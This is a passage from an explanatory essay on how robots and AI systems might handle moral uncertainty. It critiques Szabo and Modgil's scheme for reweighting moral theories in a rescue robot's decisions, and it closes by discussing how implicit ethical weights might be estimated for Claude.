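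The adjustment does change the decision in another of their examples, where every theory under consideration prefers the left room and the robot still goes right. The deontological rule gives way to a two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. Ordinary utilitarianism still values the rooms at 1 and 0, and the two-level theory values them at 4 and 3. FROBO is now worse at predicting consequences, so only the two-level theory's rule to rescue people, which applies to the right room, is fully reliable. After the multiplication, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but about 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The totals are

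left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.61

This violates the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory ranks one act above another, the overall ranking should too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods for adjusting and combining weights can also violate this principle.

They don't regard this as a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In the best-known case, by their account, each department at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher proportion of its female applicants than of its male ones. But the university as a whole admitted a higher proportion of men, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

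The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the difference in weights at Berkeley reflected where people had actually applied, while FROBO's comes from Szabo and Modgil's rule, and its result depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If the two-level theory valued the rooms at 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, it would prefer the left room by as much as before, but the totals would be 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and FROBO would go left. With a single credence for each theory, subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's values would lower both totals equally, so the choice would stay the same.

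A deeper problem is that the reliability of a robot's calculations isn't a reason to believe or disbelieve a moral theory. Utilitarianism doesn't become less probable when FROBO runs out of time, and it can't be more probable for one room than for the other. The robot is uncertain about the facts, and it can allow for this in the values. Suppose that the insulin will save 20 people if the blockade lasts and nobody if it ends soon. If the probability that it lasts is *p*, saving the insulin will save an expected 20*p* lives, compared with one in the other room. Utilitarianism then favours saving the insulin whenever *p* is above 0.05, even if FROBO can't forecast any better than a coin toss. A poor forecast is a reason to use a less extreme value of *p*, but the credence in utilitarianism stays at 0.6.

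A designer might still want a shortcut like Szabo and Modgil's, because estimating *p* takes time. In a burning building, a crude discount could lead to better decisions than a careful calculation that finishes too late. But numbers adjusted this way are settings for a control system, and the designer should judge them by how well the robot performs. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that their formulas describe how people adjust their credences or how agents ought to.

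Some situations do bear on whether a theory is true. Szabo and Modgil mention a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which would keep out an ambulance when someone is injured. They would lower the credence of rule-based theories in unexpected situations like this. If a theory does forbid the ambulance, that is evidence against the theory in every situation, not only this one. A designer who lowered the theory's weight for this decision and restored it for the next would be ignoring that evidence.

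### Systems without explicit weights

Some developers describe how they want a system to handle moral uncertainty without assigning weights to moral theories. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic wrote, for example, that it wants Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty across different ethical views and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other.

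Claude is a language model that acquired its dispositions in training, so Anthropic has no setting where it could enter 0.4 for utilitarianism. Researchers could estimate weights from Claude's answers to moral dilemmas, much as Martinho and colleagues estimated the commuters' weights from their choices. They would then have to show that those weights measured how probable Claude takes each theory to be, not just how often it gives answers the theory would support.
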